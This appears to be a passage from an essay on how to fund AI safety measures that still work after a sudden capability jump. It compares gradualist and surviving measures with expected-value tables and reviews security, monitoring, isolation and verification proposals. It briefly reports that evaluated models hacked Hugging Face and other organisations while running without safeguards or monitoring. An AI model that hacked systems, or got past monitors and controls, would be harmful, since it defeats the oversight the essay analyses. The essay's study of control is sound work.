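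Developers could make it easier to see whether their security works. For example, a company could hire outsiders to try to steal a worthless file the size of its model weights, and publish how long they took or how much they got. People could then compare the results from year to year. The results would reflect the skill of today's attackers, so they would still be of little use for predicting what happens after a jump in that skill, but the test would clearly show the value of a cap on outgoing data.

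Legible results can also be about the wrong thing. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI warns that published evaluations may not reflect how developers run their models. OpenAI has said that it deliberately left safeguards off during the evaluation in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three organisations. Good scores for a public model with safeguards are poor evidence about an internal model without them, and an unnoticed jump would happen first in the internal model.

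### Or a shortage of grantmakers?

Neglect may simply reflect a shortage of people to make grants and start projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post, a Coefficient Giving staff member writes that the funder has too few people to give away its money, and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post lists dozens of projects that somebody should start, including technology for verifying agreements, and says that many important gaps have attracted no good applications.

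Starting a new organisation takes much more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than renewing a grant, because the grantmaker has to identify the gap, find a founder and help the project start. If most of the organisations that are ready to use money work on evaluations or alignment research, they will keep receiving it, even if every grantmaker cares about jumps.

One reader was sceptical and named five groups that could each use another $10 million immediately. The list included METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate models, but nobody who builds chip controls or secure data centres. That fits the staff member's explanation quite well, because established groups that could grow are easier to think of than groups that don't exist. The post's author replied that an organisation may be able to use more money, but not well enough to beat the funder's other options.

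Funders' preference for work with visible results and a shortage of grantmakers probably both matter, but the published figures don't show how much each matters. If funders undervalue work without such results, they should change how they judge proposals, but if nobody is applying, they should look for founders. Coefficient Giving says it now does more of this.

### How likely must a jump be?

A simple model shows when a surviving measure is the better use of money. Suppose a gradualist measure is worth *g* if no jump comes and nothing if one does. A surviving measure costs the same and is worth *r* in both cases, but *r* is smaller than *g*. If *p* is the chance of a jump, the surviving measure has the higher expected value when

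*r* > (1 − *p*) × *g*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *r*/*g*

If a measure that survives a jump is 80 per cent as good in ordinary times as a rival that a jump would make useless, it has the higher expected value when the chance of a jump is above 20 per cent.

This comparison gives success the same weight with or without a jump. But a measure that works after a jump may prevent much more harm, because other protections have failed and the model is more dangerous. Suppose success counts three times as much after a jump. With *g* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and a 10 per cent chance of a jump, the surviving measure is worth 0.8 × (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.96 and the gradualist one 0.90, so the surviving measure is worth more even at half the earlier probability.

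The table shows the chance of a jump at which the two measures are equally good.

| Value of the surviving measure without a jump, compared with its rival | Outcomes count equally | Outcomes count triple after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 57% |

How useful a measure is in ordinary times matters at least as much as the probability of a jump, which is what people argue about. A measure that would survive a jump, and is nearly as useful as its rival until then, is worth funding even for someone who thinks jumps are unlikely. One that does little in ordinary times is worth funding only if a jump is very likely.

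In the model, *p* is the chance of a jump large enough to defeat the gradualist measure at some point in the years that the money covers, not the chance that the next AI model will jump. If each AI model had a one-in-ten chance of being five months ahead of the trend, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such jump among ten models would be about 65 per cent. However, a gradualist measure with a good margin might withstand a jump of that size, so *p* for that measure could be much lower. Two funders who agree about AI progress can therefore need different values of *p* if they are considering different measures.

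### Splitting the money

Under the first model, a funder should put everything into one measure, which is rarely sensible because returns diminish. The first few security engineers at a company fix the worst faults and leave less for later ones to do, and the same is true of evaluators.

Suppose instead that the value of each measure grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money buys twice the protection. Suppose also that the two values add up. With *r* at 80 per cent of *g*, the best split is:

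| Chance of a jump | Share for the surviving measure |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 10%, outcomes count equally | 44% |
| 10%, outcomes count triple after a jump | 53% |

People who disagree strongly about the chance of a jump should therefore disagree only moderately about the budget. Even someone who rules out a jump should give 39 per cent to the measure that survives one, because it also helps without a jump. If that measure now received only 10 per cent, the chance of a jump were 10 per cent, and outcomes counted equally with or without a jump, the next dollar spent on it would do about 2.7 times as much good as a dollar spent on the gradualist measure.

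Nobody knows what share of spending goes to measures that survive a jump, so this can't show that the field is underspending. It would help if funders could sort their own grants this way. A funder that found a share of 10 per cent would have a good reason to look for more of these measures to support, while one that found 45 per cent could reasonably leave the split alone.

The square-root assumption also fits some measures badly. A half-finished isolated data centre gives less than half the protection of a finished one, and a licensing system for chips does little until it covers most of them. The first $10 million for such a measure may achieve almost nothing on its own but make the next $100 million useful. In that case, a funder with a small budget should either pay for the design work, so that a richer funder can build on it, or support something else.

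### "Nobody could afford it"

Google DeepMind's safety plan has an economic argument against preparing for arbitrary jumps. The less predictable AI progress is, the wider the safety margins must be, and at the extreme no company could afford them. A developer can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but DeepMind considers this too expensive as a general strategy. The plan does allow for sudden improvements, as long as they aren't too large, too frequent or too general.

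The more often surprises come, the less the field can rely on emergency efforts. If an emergency effort takes three months, a surprise every two years occupies the staff for an eighth of the time, and one every four months occupies them for three quarters of it. The Institute for Progress worries about a world in which automated research brings a leap like Claude Mythos's every week or even every day. No emergency effort could keep up with that, so the protection would have to be in place already.

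A developer can prepare for a capability jump equal to a year of progress and accept that it has no answer to one equal to a century. DeepMind is right that guarding against unlimited surprise is impractical, but the case for measures that still help after a jump doesn't require it.

Protecting against a larger jump also doesn't always take more effort. A monitor needs a wider safety margin for each extra month of unexpected progress, but disconnecting a computer from the internet takes the same effort whether the model on it gains five months or five years. Disconnection closes only that route, and its main drawback is that it inconveniences staff every day, even if no jump ever comes. For measures like this, a developer should ask how much it can let work slow down, and on which models.

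### "Nothing would help anyway"

Some people argue that the possibility of very large jumps is a reason against spending more on measures that survive a jump. If a system went from harmless to far beyond human ability overnight, it might get past every safeguard, including the ones that survive moderate jumps. They conclude that money spent on those measures would then be wasted, and that people should concentrate on the futures in which they have a chance.

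A reader responding to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post about OpenAI's strategy, estimated humanity's chance of survival in two scenarios. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard. The reader guessed that the chance would be 1 per cent, falling to zero if AI companies accelerated. In the second, unused compute and other resources largely determine how AI develops, and alignment is merely tricky. Acceleration might then raise the chance from 5 to 50 per cent. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without it, and almost all of the difference comes from the second scenario.

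The futility view is right that a future in which every measure fails gives no reason to prefer one measure to another. But the view holds only if most jumps are overwhelming, and jumps can be of any size.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of no serious jump, a 15 per cent chance of a moderate one that only surviving measures withstand, and a 5 per cent chance of one that defeats everything. With *r* at 0.8, *g* at 1 and outcomes counting triple after a moderate jump, the surviving measure is worth 1.00 and the gradualist one 0.80. If the chance of a moderate jump is instead 5 per cent and that of an overwhelming one 15 per cent, the surviving measure is worth 0.76, less than the gradualist one. Someone who believes that nearly all jumps would be overwhelming should therefore spend on gradualist measures. The best-documented recent jump, Mythos Preview's, was worth about five months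 of progress, which is some evidence that moderate jumps deserve attention but doesn't show how likely overwhelming ones are.

### Paying for smoother progress

Instead of preparing for jumps, people could try to make them less likely. The 2023 post lays out this case as its authors understand OpenAI's version of it, though neither author fully accepts it. It has four steps:

1. Slow, continuous progress is safer than a fast, discontinuous takeoff.
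2. Slow, continuous progress is more likely if powerful AI arrives soon. There are fewer leading companies to coordinate now, and less unused compute that could suddenly go into a single model.
3. A month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments tend to act only once they see something happening.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely, for instance by using each generation of AI to help align the next.

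The case even implies that a leading company might be right to use all the compute it can get, so that no overhang builds up. It should also release its models, or the public and the government may see a sudden leap when someone else releases something similar.

In the simple model, this kind of spending lowers *p*, the chance of a jump. With a 20 per cent chance and equal weights, the two measures are both worth 0.80. If smoother progress halves that chance, the gradualist measure is worth 0.90, more than the other. A funder who could halve the chance of a jump cheaply should do that first, and it would also make every evaluation and staged release more useful.

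Probably no one can control how fast takeoff goes. One reader objected that the speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies have more influence over when takeoff begins. Using up spare compute also wouldn't prevent every jump, because a new training method can appear no matter how many chips are in use.

Some of the paper's assumptions are also out of date. It was written when the leading companies were all Western, and it assumed this made coordination easier. The Institute for Progress now puts Chinese and open-weight models only about eight months behind the frontier, which makes it harder to argue that hurrying preserves a small group of cautious companies.

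Hurrying leaves less time to prepare. Another reader suggested that delaying might gain six months now but lose three months later, when the systems are more powerful. By that guess, hurrying is better only if a month during the takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month today. This could be true for experiments on powerful models, but it is much less plausible for secure buildings and new chips, which take years however capable the models are. A plan that relies on hurrying therefore makes these measures less likely to be ready.

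Taking smaller steps between models also smooths progress, without any hurry, and works well alongside measures that survive a jump.

### Proposals that don't depend on a jump

Fist and colleagues wrote 23 proposals, published by the Institute for Progress in August 2026, that are meant to be worth adopting under uncertainty. They require each one to impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. The proposals should also target only serious and irreversible harms, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

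In the model, a proposal that passes the first test has an *r* close to *g*, or even above it. Nobody then has to settle how likely a jump is. But "low-regret" doesn't mean that a proposal would survive a jump, as a comparison of the seven areas shows:

| Area | Proposals | Would it help after a jump that nobody has noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Indirectly, since outsiders might notice sooner |
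| Government expertise | 3 | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| Guidelines for rapid progress | 1 | Mostly once someone notices |
| Verification technology | 6 | Yes, if it is in place and enforces a limit |
| Resilience | 2 | Yes, in many cases |
| Extending the US lead | 7 | Partly, mainly through weight security |
| International cooperation | 2 | Mostly once someone notices |

Resilience means society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack, whatever model the attacker used. Proposals for improving it include using AI to repair widely used open-source software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling respirators. A respirator filters a virus whether or not AI helped design the virus, and it would also be useful in an ordinary pandemic. Repaired software is less certain to stay secure, because a more capable model may find flaws that earlier models missed. The Institute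 for Progress says that biological attacks are cheaper and quicker to prepare than the defences against them, which is a reason to start on the defences early.

Verification researchers mainly lack access to AI hardware and an organisation responsible for making the technology ready. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions, but a $30 million cluster would take 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. One proposal is a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to provide both the hardware access and the organisation.

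The consortium would also run a contest that could make progress visible. Each team would get a small computing cluster and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. If a verification method survived several rounds, researchers could show funders that record, much as they can show a score on an evaluation. The contest would need new rounds with the newest models, since a method that today's teams can't beat might fail against better AI.

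Some of the other proposals could also cause regret. Seven of the 23 aim to extend the US lead over other countries, and two of those call for more electricity and easier construction of data centres. A longer lead could help the US deal with a jump, but only if it used the extra time for that. More computing power could also speed up AI progress. Someone who fears jumps might support the verification and resilience proposals and reject these.

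The low-regret test also tends to exclude pure insurance, meaning measures that cost a lot and help only in a disaster. Running research on a completely isolated network may be one such measure. The Institute for Progress proposes agreed guidelines for weight security and a prototype in a government facility, which would cost much less than giving every frontier developer that level of protection. Whether the full version is worth paying for still depends on how likely a damaging theft or jump is and how much worse the harm would be without that protection.
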